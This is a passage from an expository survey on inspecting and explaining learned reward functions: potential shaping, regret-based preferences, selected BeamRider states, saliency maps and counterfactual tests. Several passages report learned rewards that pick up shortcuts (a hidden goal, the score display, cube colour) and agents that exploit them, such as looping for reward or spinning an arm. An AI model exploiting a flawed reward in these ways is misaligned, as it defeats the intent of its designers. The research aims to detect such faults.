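*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this never changes which policy is best. It also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy look best.

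In one version of the boat game, each move gives a reward of −0.1, and catching the crate adds 1 and ends the game. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The table shows the reward for each move under the original function and two shaped versions. One shaped version uses a potential of −0.3 for each square between boat and crate. The other uses the best return still available from each state as its potential, which is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at three, two and one squares away.

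| Move | Original reward | Shaped by distance | Shaped by best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 squares away to 2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| From 2 squares away to 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| From 1 square away to the crate | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| From 2 squares away back to 3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Under all three functions, the best plan is to go straight to the crate. From three squares away, that trip earns 0.7, 1.6 or 0. Compared with the original, any detour to the crate from the same start also gains 0.9 under the distance version and loses 0.7 under the other, so the order of the routes never changes. But the highest-reward examples would differ greatly. Catching the crate stands out in the original, while in the last column it has a reward of zero, like any other sensible move, and only the retreat has a nonzero reward.

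Shaping also explains when subtracting a constant from the reward is harmless. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the potential is 100 in every state except the end of the task, where it must be 0. Each ordinary move then loses 1, and the move that ends the task loses 100. Losing 1 on every move forever would also total 100 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by finishing early. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves out this larger final loss, so it can make an agent head for the nearest rock to end the task.

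The remaining ambiguity depends on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between complete trajectories cannot rule out potential shaping if the potential is the same in every starting state. Comparisons between segments of every possible length determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero. If people choose the step 67% of the time, its reward is ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.7. However, people could not sensibly make this comparison, because they would have to say whether they prefer one video frame to nothing.

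Short clips of equal length fall between these cases. Suppose a person compares a clip of approaching the crate from three squares away with a clip of retreating from two. They should choose at random under the original rewards but choose the approach 65% of the time under the distance version. So clips can reveal some shaping that complete trips don't. Skalse and colleagues left the exact result for segments of limited length to future work. Their proofs also assume unlimited data and errors that follow the logistic formula exactly. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their choices would show which return is larger but not by how much.

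Zhang and Kashima's reward depends only on the current state. This rules out many forms of shaping, because the shaping term usually also depends on the next state. Some forms remain possible, including shaping with a constant potential, as in the discounting example.

These differences occur in trained networks too. In a gridworld experiment by Michaud and colleagues (2020), the true reward was 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward network with one goal on the grid and then added another. With the second goal added, the network's output was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, yet agents trained on this output earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

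However, a strange reward can also contain errors, rather than being a harmless variant of the true one. Jenner and Gleave used shaping to hide the pattern in a gridworld with one rewarded square, and their simplification method recovered something close to the original. When they applied the method to rewards learned from simulated comparisons, the results stayed noisy. They concluded that the network had learned real errors, and perhaps also a shaped version of the true reward.

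### When people judge decisions

So far, we have assumed that a person compares two segments by adding up the rewards in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues against this assumption with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it, and the rewards add up to 0. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape, which reduces its reward, so adding up the rewards favors the car that is about to crash.

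The paper proposes that people judge by regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Regret favors the car that escapes. Regret also predicted people's choices in a gridworld task better than summed rewards did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states that the two accounts agree when both segments start in the same state and end when the task ends, and the environment is deterministic. Segments from the middle of a game usually fail at least one of these conditions.

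Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people judge by regret but the training method assumes summed rewards, the network approximates the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage is how much an action changes the expected return compared with acting optimally. The last column of the table shows it for the boat game, where the best action in every state gets 0 and every mistake gets a negative number.

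An agent trained on exact advantages would still behave optimally, which helps explain why the standard method works well despite its doubtful assumption. But if small errors in the advantages make the rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent may collect more reward by circling than by finishing the task.

An inspector who mistook these numbers for ordinary rewards would misinterpret them. The worst blunders would have the largest absolute values, and catching the crate would seem not to matter. This problem did not affect Zhang and Kashima's experiments, where a program supplied the labels, but it could arise if people supplied them.

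Knox and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize the score of its next answer, ignoring the scores of later ones. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward within a longer conversation, but correct if the score is an advantage. If it is an advantage, a high score means that the answer is a good choice given the conversation so far, whether or not the conversation is good overall.

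### Deleting the high-weight states

Zhang and Kashima tested whether their weights identify important state-action pairs. They used demonstrations by expert agents on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. They ranked the pairs by absolute weight and deleted the top 10%, then 20%, 30% and 40%. After each deletion, they trained an imitator, a network that learns to copy the expert's action in each state, on the remaining data. They also marked the pair before each gap as the end of an episode, so that the gap would not look like a real transition. The more the imitator's score falls, the more important the deleted pairs were for training it.

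Deleting 40% of the pairs at random left the imitators' performance unchanged on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper and lowered it by about 10% on Ant. Deleting pairs by weight hurt performance on all four robots, and on every robot except Ant the score dropped significantly after the first 10% of pairs were deleted. Pairs selected by weight evidently matter more to the imitators than pairs selected at random.

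The results for deletion by absolute reward are unclear because the paper contradicts itself. In the main text, Zhang and Kashima write that it had little effect on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and began to work on Hopper only after 20% of the data had been deleted. In the caption to the figure with these results, they write that it was effective, compared with random deletion, only on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They also suggest in the main text that states with large rewards mark the completion of a task rather than the decisions that lead to it, but this explanation would lose much of its support if the caption were correct. On either account, deletion by weight worked on more of the robots than deletion by absolute reward did.

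The test measures how much each state-action pair matters for imitation. The imitator never receives a reward, so a pair counts as important if the imitator can't work out the right action from the rest of the data. A rare moment when the robot regains its balance could therefore matter a great deal even if it isn't rewarded. A highly rewarded stride could matter little because the data contain thousands like it.

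The smoothing penalty may also give the weights an advantage over random deletion, because deleting the highest-weighted tenth of states probably removes whole stretches of movement. Random deletion usually leaves a near-copy on either side of each gap, so the imitator can still learn almost the same thing. Deleting random stretches of the same length would be a fairer comparison.

Zhang and Kashima limited the test to expert data because ordinary recordings contain bad decisions, and deleting those could improve the imitator. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the failures that a reward function penalizes get high weights. The Atari recordings included no expert demonstrations, so for BeamRider the only evidence that high-weight states are important comes from looking at the screens.

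## What can a person learn by inspecting the selected states?

Zhang and Kashima inspected 60 BeamRider screens, one from each of 60 segments. The segments came from the first ten trajectories in the data. Half of them had served as training data for the reward function, and half were new to it. In each segment, the researchers took the state with the largest absolute weight and viewed it together with the state before and the state after. They then sorted the 60 cases into ten categories of their own and decided which categories were critical to the game. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

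| What the selected screen shows | Screens | Share | Judged critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's ship is destroyed | 15 | 25% | Yes |
| The agent has fired with enemies present | 10 | 16.7% | Yes |
| Enemies are approaching | 7 | 11.7% | Yes |
| An enemy is destroyed | 7 | 11.7% | Yes |
| Enemies and enemy missiles are approaching | 2 | 3.3% | Yes |
| The agent has fired with enemies and enemy missiles present | 2 | 3.3% | Yes |
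| An enemy is destroyed with other enemies and missiles present | 2 | 3.3% | Yes |
| The ship is flying in open space | 7 | 11.7% | No |
| The screen flickers and nothing else happens | 5 | 8.3% | No |
| The agent has fired in open space | 3 | 5% | No |

Of the 60 screens, 45 (75%) showed something the researchers considered critical, and 15 (25%) did not. If the screens were independent draws, the true share of non-critical screens could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%.

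The selection is evidently not random, because players lose ships only now and then and wrecks would hardly make up a quarter of a random list. But the table doesn't show which of these events the function rewards and which it punishes, because Zhang and Kashima ranked the states by absolute weight and did not report the rewards of the 60 screens. A reader who knows BeamRider will assume that shooting down an enemy increases the reward and losing the ship reduces it, but that assumption comes from knowing the game rather than from the examples.

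### Late events and a flickering screen

Zhang and Kashima inferred two faults in the reward function from these screens. First, it detects events late. In the largest category, the number of remaining lives has already dropped by the selected screen, and they would have preferred a high weight on the screen where the missile hits. Second, it fails to distinguish between things that happen together. The screen flickers when the agent's ship or an enemy is destroyed, which would explain why five screens with only flicker also got high weights.

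The lateness may be due more to the labels than to this model. Suppose a missile hits on one screen and the number of lives drops five screens later. A label compares the totals of two 60-screen segments, so if a segment contains both screens, its total is the same whichever one has the penalty. Only a segment that starts or ends between the two screens can help show which one should have it. A 60-screen segment can include at least one of the screens in 65 different positions, and 55 of those include both. Only the other 10, about 15%, provide any information about the timing, and the labels are also noisy.

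In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) also ask people to tick reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance from obstacles or a shorter path, and train the reward model to predict these reasons. An inspector could learn from this what mattered to the people who gave the labels, but not when it mattered, because the model predicts the reasons from an average over the whole clip.

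A late penalty probably does the agent little harm, since with a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of five screens shrinks it by about 5%. The delay is a bigger problem for the person inspecting the states, who sees the wreck but not the mistake that led to it.

Flicker could be more serious because it occurs both when an enemy is destroyed and when the player's ship is destroyed, and a player would want to distinguish the two. A function that responded only to flicker would give both events the same reward. This would be the same kind of mistake that the car makes when it learns to brake whenever the dashboard light is on.

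But a less worrying explanation is that, because of the smoothing penalty, a screen that flickers next to an explosion could share the explosion's high weight and still have almost no reward. The rewards of the five flicker screens would help distinguish these explanations.

Zhang and Kashima masked the game's score but don't mention masking the number of lives, so the drop in that number is a third possible reason for the wrecks' higher weight. A person looking at a wreck screen sees the explosion, the flicker and the lower number together, and can't tell from the picture alone which of them raised the weight.

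### Critical to the game or to the reward

Zhang and Kashima describe the last three categories as unimportant "from the authors' point of view", which is that of people who know how to play BeamRider. This view is reasonable for judging whether high weights fall on important moments in the game, but less suitable for finding out what the function rewards. If the function has learned something wrong, a faithful selection of examples should include screens that look wrong to a good player, so the 15 "failures" could be the most informative part of the table.

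The ten screens in open space have three possible explanations. The function may give empty space a large reward or penalty, which would be a fault in the reward. The reward may be tiny and only the weight large, which the formula allows. Or nothing may have happened in those segments, since every segment has to supply one screen even if its highest weight is low.

Zhang and Kashima write that the weights in the failed categories were large, but they don't give the figures. In a separate illustration, they show the agent firing in open space as an example of a weight close to zero. The same description therefore fits both high-weight and low-weight screens, so it leaves out whatever distinguishes them.

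The screens that look right need the same scrutiny. In the standard Atari benchmark, the reward is the change in the game's score, and BeamRider doesn't deduct points for a lost ship. If Zhang and Kashima's labelling program used this reward, as seems likely, then losing the ship never directly counted against a segment. Segments with a wreck could still have low totals, because a wrecked ship can't shoot anything. The function may have learned to treat wrecks as a sign of a low-scoring segment, much as it may have learned to treat flicker as a sign of destruction. Only the wreck is critical to a player, but both could help predict the labels as stand-ins for points scored or missed.

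Zhang and Kashima also didn't sort low-weight states into categories for comparison, and they show only one example. If 75% of ordinary screens also contained enemies, missiles or explosions, the selection would be no better than chance at finding critical moments, though it would still favor wrecks. If the figure were 30%, the selection would find critical moments at two and a half times the usual rate. The comparison matters most for categories like approaching enemies, which must be common in a game about shooting them. The deletion test compared weights with random selection, but only on the robot tasks, where no states were inspected.

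They also don't report how a second person interpreted the screens. They put all the pictures and videos online, so someone else could sort them, ideally mixed with low-weight screens and without knowing which were which. People would probably agree about the wrecks but might disagree about whether a distant enemy makes a screen critical.

### How often people guess wrong

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how reliably people can correctly describe a model's behavior from a group of examples. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photos on which an object-detection model had done badly, and asked them to describe the kind of photo that caused the errors, such as broccoli on pizza. Two algorithms had assembled some of the groups, and the others were random samples of the model's errors.

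The researchers then looked for new photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object in general. They found enough photos to check 136 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. The figure was 35% for the random errors, and 49% and 73% for the two algorithms. Only the difference between 73% and 35% was statistically significant.

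Descriptions that fitted the examples well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the algorithms' groups. People also saw different things in the same photos. The three students who looked at each group all gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

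Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms mislead people because the algorithms look for errors. A group of snowy stop signs might contain only the ones that the model missed and leave out many others that it detected easily. Selecting states by weight carries the same risk. The seven screens of approaching enemies have high weights, but there could be hundreds of similar screens with weights near zero, which the selection method would never show.

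The tasks differ in that the students had to guess what a set of photos had in common, while recognizing a destroyed spaceship takes little guesswork. But concluding from "these screens show a destroyed ship" that "the function responds to destroyed ships" takes a further inference, and that kind of inference was wrong about half the time in the study.

### What sixty screens can miss

Suppose that 1% of all selected states show a certain fault. Sixty independent draws will miss it more often than not, although they will usually catch a fault that affects 5%:

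$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55, \qquad 0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$$

A person would have to look at 299 screens to have a 95% chance of seeing the 1% fault at least once. Seeing it once may not be enough, since a single odd screen is easy to dismiss.

A rate of one or two per cent is not far-fetched. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) involved a model that classifies birds by comparing each new photo with learned image patches, called prototypes. The researchers had planted distracting patches in the training photos on purpose. They then looked through all 1,509 prototypes and found 27, or 1.8%, that clearly focused on a planted patch. A random sample of 60 prototypes would have contained none of the 27 about a third of the time. (They had deliberately picked a model that overfitted its training data, so this is not an estimate of how common such faults usually are.)

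The BeamRider screens weren't independent draws either, because they came from only ten trajectories. Suppose a fault appears in one trajectory in ten, perhaps because only a late stage of the game triggers it, and affects half of the selected states there. It still makes up 5% of selected states overall. With six segments from each trajectory, which fits Zhang and Kashima's numbers, the chance of missing it is:

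$$\left(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5^6\right)^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Independent draws would miss it only 5% of the time. Inspecting 60 segments from 60 different trajectories would have taken no longer, and 250 trajectories were available.

Inspecting more segments would not reveal an event that always has a lower weight than another event in its segment. For example, if the agent's ship is hit in the same segment as it shoots down an enemy, only one of these events can be selected. A fault that appears only alongside wrecks could stay hidden if the wrecks always had higher weights.

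In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had ten language reward models score every possible one-token answer rather than a sample. A token is a word or part of a word, and the models' vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

In one of the smaller models, the highest scores went to words like "freedom", "love" and "life", which look perfectly sensible. The lowest went mostly to scraps of computer code, but the second-lowest of all was "homosexuals", just below "jihadists". An inspector who had looked only at the best answers would have found nothing wrong. (Selecting by absolute weight, as Zhang and Kashima do, at least allows both extremes onto the list.)

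Most words are bad answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, so a low score alone doesn't prove prejudice. Asking the opposite question helps. When Christian and colleagues searched for the worst short answers in another model, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers for both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. This suggests that the model penalized any mention of the group, regardless of the question. They suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers that reward models learn from.

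Christian and colleagues also used the complete ranking to find that common words scored higher than rare ones in five of the ten models, after allowing for how positive each word is. A list of extremes would not have shown this. However, complete rankings are practical only for very short answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already gives over 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, they used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to push the score up or down, which can miss answers just as a sample can.

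### Examples that don't fit

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples, which they call prototypes, are rarely enough to convey a complex set of data. People also need to see criticisms, the cases that the prototypes leave out. The paper's method finds both.

It relies on a measure k of how similar two cases are. For any case x, it compares the average similarity to all n cases in the data with the average similarity to the m chosen prototypes z:

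$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j)$$

The criticisms are the cases where f is furthest from zero, with an extra term that favors variety. In the boat game, suppose 60 of 100 screens show open water, 20 show a crate and 20 show a rock. Let k be 1 for two screens of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If the prototypes are seven open-water screens and three crate screens, f is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 for open water, 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for crates and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for rocks. The rock screens are therefore selected as criticisms, because none of the prototypes shows a rock.

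A small pilot study, described in Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, supported showing people criticisms as well as prototypes. Four people had to assign a new animal picture to one of six groups, such as types of fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with random examples and 56% with all the images. They took about 82 seconds per question with prototypes and criticisms, compared with 62 with prototypes alone.

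Four people are far too few to establish a difference of 12.5 points, especially as the results varied widely. More strikingly, seeing every image was hardly better than seeing a few random ones, which suggests that the choice of images matters more than the number.

Later work has added little evidence about what people learn from examples. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) found that criticisms were more varied and more unusual than prototypes, but it used automatic measures, which show only that the method selects what it is meant to select. *AIDE* (2024) presents examples that oppose a model's prediction as well as examples that support it, but its user survey was small and had no control group. *SAMOSA* (2025) still relies on the 2016 pilot study as evidence that criticisms are useful, and leaves open for future work whether unusual cases help people label data. In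 *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), software testers asked for more examples close to the point where a program's behaviour changes, which is evidence of what they wanted rather than what they understood.

The case for criticisms therefore still rests mainly on the argument, which is good but needs adapting for rewards. The formula above finds screens that look different from the chosen ones, and for the BeamRider list these would mostly be ordinary screens with low weights. A more useful criticism would be a screen that fits a category's description but has a low weight or an unexpected reward, such as one where a destroyed enemy earns nothing. Johnson and colleagues make a similar suggestion for their own task, that tools should look for examples that contradict a person's hypothesis. Existing tools mostly look for more examples like those that support it. Several participants in their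 study wanted to see more photos, and one wanted to use them to test a description.

### Inspection as a source of hypotheses

A defender of inspection could accept most of these objections and reply that inspection is meant to produce hypotheses, which doesn't require representative examples or inspectors who are always right. Five flickering screens are enough to suggest that the function may respond to flicker, a possibility few people would otherwise have considered. Zhang and Kashima likewise present the two faults they found as hints about how to improve reward learning.

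Some evidence supports this reply. In Johnson and colleagues' study, the better algorithm's groups led to correct descriptions twice as often as random errors did. A developer who can easily check ten descriptions would find seven correct ones useful.

The word lists made Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models undervalue mentions of certain groups. As a next step, they compared the models' rankings with one based on 1.8 million choices that volunteers had made on a website between pairs of things, people and ideas. "Black people" came about 200th among more than 7,000 items in the volunteers' ranking, but its average rank across the reward models was about 6,600th. The volunteers weren't a representative sample of the public, but their choices hadn't been used to form the hypothesis.

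But inspection can only suggest patterns that people can notice. Christian and colleagues needed a regression to find the advantage of common words. In BeamRider, if the reward depended on a faint combination of pixels, the selected screens could still look like ordinary play, and inspectors would group them under "approaching enemies" without noticing the pixels.

The flicker hypothesis is at least easy to test. Someone could edit the flicker out of the screens on which an enemy or the agent's ship is destroyed, add it to screens of open space, and run the reward function on both sets. If the rewards hardly change, the function doesn't depend on the flicker, and something else must explain the five screens.

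## Can selected states be turned into a feature-based explanation?

The 60 BeamRider screens suggested that the reward function might respond to flicker. To turn such a suggestion into a feature-based explanation, someone has to select states, find which parts of each state change the reward, name what those parts have in common, and then run a counterfactual test that changes only the named property. Zhang and Kashima selected the states and named the categories, but they did not measure which parts of the screens affected the reward or test altered screens.

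### Finding the parts that matter

A saliency map colours each part of an input according to how strongly the output depends on it. The simplest kind uses gradients. For a screen x made up of pixels x₁, x₂ and so on, the map shows how fast the reward changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial R(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

An occlusion map uses larger changes. A program blurs one patch p of the screen, runs the reward function again, records the difference, and repeats this for every other patch:

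$$o_p = R(x) - R(x \text{ with } p \text{ blurred})$$

Gradient maps and occlusion maps can disagree. In the boat game, removing the crate lowers the reward from 0.7 to −0.2, so blurring the crate would probably change the reward a lot. But if darkening the crate slightly doesn't change the reward, the gradient there is zero, and a gradient map leaves out the most important object on the screen. Michaud and colleagues used gradients for small gridworlds, where a single pixel can be an object, and occlusion for Atari games, where a ball or a ship covers a block of pixels. They also tried several more elaborate methods, which worked poorly.

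With Zhang and Kashima's model, someone also has to decide what to map. The reward is the weight w times the unweighted score u, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i} = u\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_i} + w\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose flicker raises the weight of a screen whose unweighted score is close to zero. The flicker would stand out on a map of the weight, which would explain why the screen was selected, but it would hardly show on a map of the reward. Only the reward map would be relevant to what an agent learns to do.

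### A reward for hiding the goal

In the gridworld that Michaud and colleagues studied, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 image towards a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward function takes the images before and after a move as input. To compute the true reward, a program finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second.

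The researchers trained a network to predict the true reward directly, which is easier than learning from comparisons, and drew gradient maps for six moves. The network's output depended almost entirely on the second image, so it could not be following the true procedure. They guessed that it had learned a shortcut. An agent standing on the goal hides it, so the network could output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was.

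To test this guess, they made images by hand that would never occur in the game:

| Hand-made move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goal blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Strongly negative |

The first two results match the guess. The third does not, because the guess predicts a reward of 0 however many goals are visible. A better description is that visible goals lower the reward from 1, and enough of them lower it far below zero. The map alone could not have shown this, because it indicated where the network was sensitive but not what it computed.

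As described earlier, agents trained on this odd reward still did well when the researchers added a second goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that these agents would fail badly in a world with an object that deletes all the goals, because reaching it would earn the learned reward but none of the true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest

For the Atari games, Michaud and colleagues again trained the networks to predict the true reward, this time from the four latest frames. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the occlusion maps were brightest around the ball. In the submarine game Seaquest, they were brightest around the score display. This is because Seaquest updates the displayed score at the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward from whether those pixels change. Breakout updates the score one step later, too late to help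 predict the reward.

The researchers then removed the display from both games. The Breakout network's predictions stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's became much noisier. This confirms that the Seaquest network relied on the display, and it supports Zhang and Kashima's decision to mask the scores.

But the effect on agents was smaller than the noise suggests. Agents trained on the learned Seaquest reward averaged 712 points with the display and 540 without it, a fall of 24%. The scores of agents trained on the true reward fell by 47%, from 1,746 to 934, even though removing the display did not change that reward. So at least some of the drop in scores did not come from the reward function. Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in output as equally important, but some large changes, such as potential shaping, do not affect which behaviour is best.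 A feature can therefore change the reward function's output a lot without much affecting what the agent does.

### Reading too much into a map

Michaud and colleagues treated their maps as a source of guesses, but other researchers have often not tested the explanations their maps suggested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further experiment.

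They then tested three such explanations, using versions of Atari games that let a researcher move objects or change the score. These were maps of agents' decisions, not of reward functions, but people interpret both the same way.

In Breakout, the brightness of the maps around a tunnel in the bricks evidently depended on the tunnel's location as well as on the tunnel itself. The maps light up around the tunnel, which fits the best-known explanation, that agents learn to aim the ball through it. But if the agent recognized tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves sideways. Instead, it faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

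In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agents did worse, to different degrees, while the maps stayed much the same. The agents therefore depended on the score, but the maps did not show how.

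The third explanation, that Amidar agents watch for nearby enemies, was based on enemies seeming brighter when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness had at most a weak relation, and moving the enemies nearer or further away made almost no difference. This is a reason to be cautious about the BeamRider list, where "enemies are approaching" is one of the larger categories and sounds just as natural.

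Atrey and colleagues also object to blurring itself, because it changes the pixels without changing anything in the game. This produces an image that the network was not trained on, so its output may mean little. They recommend changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new screen. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for such agents as primarily an exploratory tool.

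### When the inputs already have names

Naming is easier when the input is a short list of measurements instead of a picture. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robots, with inputs such as joint speeds and distances. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, the reward function picked the better of two unseen trajectories 97% of the time. But an agent trained on it learned to fold its arm and spin, and reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an agent trained on the true reward.

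The gradients helped to explain this, but only when combined with the range of each input. The reward rose only slightly with joint speed, but a small gradient can have a large effect if the input varies widely. For example, an input with a gradient of 0.01 that ranges over 200 units can change the reward by 2, while an input with a gradient of 0.5 that ranges over 1 unit can change it by only 0.5. The spinning arm reached speeds far beyond those in the training data. Someone who inspected only high-weight states from that data would have seen no fast spinning and had little reason to include speed as a feature.

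A second task shows how a name can fit every example and still be wrong. A robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth, and almost every recorded attempt approached from the front. The learned function rewarded a signed difference in position, which kept improving after the spoon passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The natural name for this feature is "closeness to the mouth", because the two properties are the same when the spoon is in front. Only a test with the spoon behind the head could distinguish them.

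*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) makes checks of this kind part of training. A tester chooses a state from the training data and asks for an explanation of its reward. The system returns the reward and a number for each named feature. If the tester rejects the explanation, the system offers one from another reward function that fits the data. The tester picks the better of the two, and training uses that choice.

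Their example is a self-driving car that has learned to stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The data contain no dogs without people, so it is unclear whether the car would stop for a dog alone. The feature numbers can show this without any new driving. If "pedestrian with dogs" has a high number and "dogs" a low one, the tester knows from a familiar scene that the function has learned the wrong thing.

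In five simple simulated tasks, this feedback usually brought agents close to the best possible performance. But the type of saliency map mattered a great deal. Many show only the size of a gradient, not its sign, so a tester could learn from them that dogs mattered but not whether the function rewarded or penalized stopping for them. On the dog task, agents trained with feedback based on such maps averaged −15.6, compared with −4.2 for agents trained without explanations and a best possible score of −2.0. Mahmud and colleagues also assume that the tester always recognizes the better explanation, which is a strong assumption about real testers.

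The dog example works because "pedestrian with dogs" is a separate input. Suppose the only inputs were h, which is 1 if a pedestrian is present, and d, which is 1 if a dog is present. One function might give stopping a reward of h × d, and another h + d. When a pedestrian and a dog are both present, both functions have a gradient of 1 for each input, so the two explanations list the same feature effects. But for a dog alone, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1. A feature list made at one state can't show whether two features matter separately or only together, because that requires removing one of them and checking how the reward changes.

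### A test for the flicker

The same goes for BeamRider, where the screen flickers both when an enemy is destroyed and when the agent loses a life. Nobody has published a test of the flicker hypothesis, so the rewards below are invented to illustrate one. A researcher takes some screens of each event, makes a version of every screen with the flash and a version without it, and averages the rewards:

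| | Enemy destroyed | Life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| No flash | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The flash adds 0.4 when an enemy is destroyed and 0.2 when a life is lost. Destroying an enemy is worth 1.0 more than losing a life with the flash, and 0.8 more without it. The average effects are:

$$\text{flash} = \frac{0.4 + 0.2}{2} = 0.3, \qquad \text{event} = \frac{1.0 + 0.8}{2} = 0.9$$

With these numbers, the function distinguishes the two events and also gives a bonus for the flash, which is somewhat larger when an enemy is destroyed. Ordinary play supplies only the top row, which can't show by itself that the flash has any effect. If the function responded only to the flash, the two columns would be equal, for example 0.4 in both with the flash and 0 in both without it. If it ignored the flash, the two rows would be equal. Adding a constant to every reward changes none of these differences.

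Recording the weights of the same screens would also show whether the flash raises the weight, the reward or both.

It is hard to change the flash and nothing else. If the network takes several frames at once, as the ones in Michaud and colleagues' experiments did, the edit has to be consistent across all of them. Even then, explosions without a flash never appeared in training, so the reward might change because the image is unfamiliar. Making equally large but meaningless edits to other screens would give some idea of how much unfamiliarity matters. A version of the game with a switch for the flash would be better than editing pixels, for the reason Atrey and colleagues give. The number of lives on display is a third feature that might affect the reward, and testing it in every combination with the other two would take eight versions of each scene instead of four.

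If the results held up, "the flash adds about 0.3" would be a feature-based explanation of these screens. It would still need testing on other screens. Adding a flash to a screen of open space should raise the reward by about 0.3, and if it doesn't, the flash adds to the reward only alongside an explosion.

### Changing one thing in robot tasks

Researchers have run tests much like this on learned rewards for robots. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built simulated scenes with a large cube and a small one, in which the preferred trajectory is always the one that handles the larger cube. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. They then swapped the colours and counted how often the reward function still favored the right trajectory. These are the results for standard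 reward functions, trained on images from one task at a time:

| Task | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube | 83% | 17% |
| Push it | 100% | 61% |
| Place it | 98% | 46% |
| Pull it | 100% | 5% |

A function that relied only on size would have the same accuracy in both columns, and one that relied only on colour would drop from 100% to 0%. The pulling function is close to the colour-only case. Inspecting more of its training examples would not have exposed the fault, because the larger cube was red in all of them, so a viewer could not have told whether the function relied on size or colour.

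To fix this, Hwang and colleagues supplied the name during training. Each comparison came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger", and an extra term in the loss pushed the reward to depend on the part of the network's internal representation that matched the reason. When they trained one function on all four tasks with these reasons, its accuracy with swapped colours was at least 96% on every task. Without the reasons, accuracy was between 53% and 87%. They knew which property to swap because they had planted it themselves, but someone with an unfamiliar reward function would first have to suspect that colour mattered.

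Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, also change one thing at a time, but to teach a reward function what to avoid. When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the cup next to the laptop and from the edge of the table. None of the models they trained on such corrections learned that the laptop was what mattered. In their other method, the person moves the laptop and the arm repeats exactly the same motion, so only the laptop's position can explain the correction. One model then learned roughly the right area to avoid, but its inputs already included each object's type and distance from the arm, specified by hand. Two models that had to work out such relations from raw positions learned to avoid too wide an area.

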